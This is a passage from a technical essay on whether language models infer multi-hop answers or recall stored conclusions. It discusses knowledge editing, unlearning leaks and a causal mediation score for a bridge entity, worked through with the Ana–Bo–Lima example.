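Later work suggests that the editing methods were also at fault. Yang and colleagues report that edits fail most when the question doesn't name the subject of the edited fact. In the Lima example, editing Bo's birthplace would be less likely to change the answer about Ana's friend than editing who the friend is. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason. The model may rely on its upper layers for Bo's birthplace when it answers the two-hop question, so an edit to the lower layers would change only the answer to the direct question.

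Yang and colleagues' method, ACE, edits two groups of neurons. Query neurons respond to the bridge entity and activate value neurons, which make the answer more likely. ACE's accuracy on multi-hop questions was higher than that of PMET, an earlier method, by 9.44 per cent on GPT-J and 37.46 per cent on Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the layers with query neurons reduced performance by 16.51 per cent, and leaving out those with value neurons by 40.45 per cent. Since both methods were compared on the same models and questions, at least some of PMET's failures came from incomplete edits rather than stored conclusions.

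An edit to a premise may miss another copy of it, perhaps in a different layer, so an unchanged conclusion is weak evidence that the model memorised that conclusion. Budding cites a 2023 replication in which edits worked about as well in other places as in those where earlier tests had located the fact. Redundancy between layers could explain this.

If the conclusion does change to the predicted answer, the evidence of inference is stronger, because the edit "Bo was born in Quito" doesn't mention Ana and the model has to connect the two. But the edit may have tied "Quito" to everything about Bo, so the experimenter also has to ask where he works. The edit may also have made the two-step route unusually strong, in which case the model could have relied on a memorised "Lima" before the edit and on the new premise afterwards.

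IFMET, an earlier editing method that Yang and colleagues discuss, uses multi-hop prompts to decide what to change in the weights. That may be useful to a developer who wants the right answer, but if the edit used questions like the one in the test, an experimenter learns little when the model answers "Quito". The experimenter should edit only the premise and save the multi-hop questions for the test.

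### Unlearning a premise

Unlearning removes a fact instead of replacing it. Wang and colleagues point out that an editor changes a premise and checks what follows from it, while a developer who wants to remove a conclusion has to work backwards to the premises that support it. More than one set of premises may support the same conclusion. If the model also knows that Bo was born in the capital of Peru, making it forget "Bo was born in Lima" won't be enough.

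*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes six ways a model might recover a fact it should have forgotten. It could follow a chain of facts, apply a general rule to a particular case, or use another name for the same thing. It could also combine several conditions, rule out the alternatives, or reason backwards from an outcome that didn't happen. The benchmark in *GONE* (2026) tests for leaks with chains of two and three facts built around each fact to be forgotten. A test that used only chains like the one from Ana to Lima would miss the other five kinds of leak.

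Suppose a developer makes a model forget Bo's birthplace, and the model also stops answering the question about Ana's friend. The model may have inferred that answer from the birthplace, or unlearning may have damaged everything connected with Bo. The second explanation is plausible because *GONE* reports that its unlearning method also lowered accuracy on facts closely connected with the target, on an older benchmark of real people and things. This is Davies's nutrient problem again, so the experimenter has to check that the model can still answer other questions about Bo and about other people born in Lima.

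If the model still answers "Lima", the result is just as ambiguous. The model may have stored the conclusion, or it may have kept the premise in a form that direct questions no longer elicit. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first fact in the chain. They take this as evidence against strictly step-by-step reasoning, but the models might have had another copy of that fact.

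### How much of the effect passes through the bridge entity?

The Dallas experiment and the failed edits both suggest that a model can reach an answer in more than one way. A useful score would therefore measure how much the answer depends on the bridge entity, rather than label the answer as either inference or recall. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating direct from indirect effects, offers a way to define such a score.

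Suppose Carl's closest friend is Dee, who was born in Quito. Let D(q, b) be the log-probability of "Lima" minus that of "Quito" when the question is about q's closest friend and the network's internal representation of the friend is b. Suppose D(Ana, Bo) = 4 and D(Carl, Dee) = −4. The total effect of asking about Carl instead of Ana is therefore to lower D by 8.

Now the experimenter asks about Ana but replaces the representation of Bo with that of Dee. If D falls from 4 to −2, the bridge entity accounts for 6 of the 8, and the share is

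$$m = \frac{D(\text{Ana},\text{Bo}) - D(\text{Ana},\text{Dee})}{D(\text{Ana},\text{Bo}) - D(\text{Carl},\text{Dee})} = \frac{4-(-2)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

A share of 1 means the whole effect of changing the person passes through the bridge entity. A share of 0 means replacing the bridge entity makes no difference, as we would expect if the model associates Ana's closest friend directly with Lima. A share between 0 and 1 means both routes contribute.

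The share gives more information than the final answer. With a share of 0.75, the model changes its answer to "Quito", as it would with a share of 1, so a test that recorded only the answer would miss the direct route. With a share of 0.25, D would fall only from 4 to 2 and the model would still answer "Lima", so the same test would miss the bridge entity's contribution.

When both routes lead to the same answer, they can replace each other, as two copies of a document can. Suppose that the log-odds of "Lima" would be 0 without either route, and that each route adds 3. With both routes, the probability of "Lima" is 99.8 per cent. Blocking one lowers it only to 95 per cent, so neither route seems to matter much by itself, although together they raise the probability from 50 per cent. Each route's share calculated from log-odds would be 0.5, which correctly shows that they contribute equally.

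Such a share means that making the model forget only a premise, or only the stored conclusion, may not be enough for a developer who wants to remove the answer. It doesn't mean there is a 50 per cent chance that the model inferred the answer. An average of 0.5 over many questions could come from a share of 0.5 on every question or from a mixture of ones and zeros. Khandelwal and Pavlick's scores cluster near the extremes, though they measure how visible the intermediate fact is, not its causal effect. If the shares do the same, an average will describe few individual answers.

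The swap should also work in the other direction. If the experimenter asks about Carl but inserts the representation of Bo, and D rises from −4 to 1, the share is 5/8, or about 0.63. The shares from the two directions would be equal if the effects of the routes added together. A difference suggests that the effect of one route depends on the other, or that the swap disturbed something else, so it makes sense to report both shares.

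A direct route from part of a question to the answer can be part of the inference rather than a shortcut around it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes a model that reasons through a series of internal states instead of written words. Blocking the answer's access to all these states reduced accuracy to 3.8 per cent, while the last number in the problem reached the answer by a largely direct route. The model needed both the internal states and the direct route. Similarly, the word "born" in the question about Ana may reach the final step directly, because it specifies what to look up about Bo. Only a route from Ana to Lima that does not identify Bo skips the inference, so the two questions in the calculation differ only in the person's name.

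The hardest part is replacing the bridge entity and nothing else. If the network holds a second representation of Bo at another position, a swap that misses it will make the share too low. If the experimenter replaces a whole activation, the swap may also carry over "Quito" or part of the direct route, which will make the share too high. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that many components of a network contribute to both the bridge entity and the final answer, although some mainly serve one or the other. In some models, it may therefore be impossible to separate the two cleanly. An experimenter could measure the share once with a narrow swap and once with a broad one, and treat the results as a rough range.

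Two checks would make the range more believable. The first is to take Bo's representation from another question, such as one about Carl's brother, which should leave the answer unchanged and give a share near 0. The second is to take Dee's representation from a question about the job rather than the birthplace of Carl's closest friend, so that "Quito" is less likely to come with it.

The same measurement could help explain how Llama 3 8B connected the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with Martin Odersky, who created her favourite programming language, Scala. An experimenter could replace the model's representation of Scala with that of Python while it answers. If the model then names Guido van Rossum, who created Python, it was probably combining the two facts when asked. If it still names Odersky, but the same swap changes its answer to questions that mention Scala by name, fine-tuning probably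 stored the conclusion in advance.
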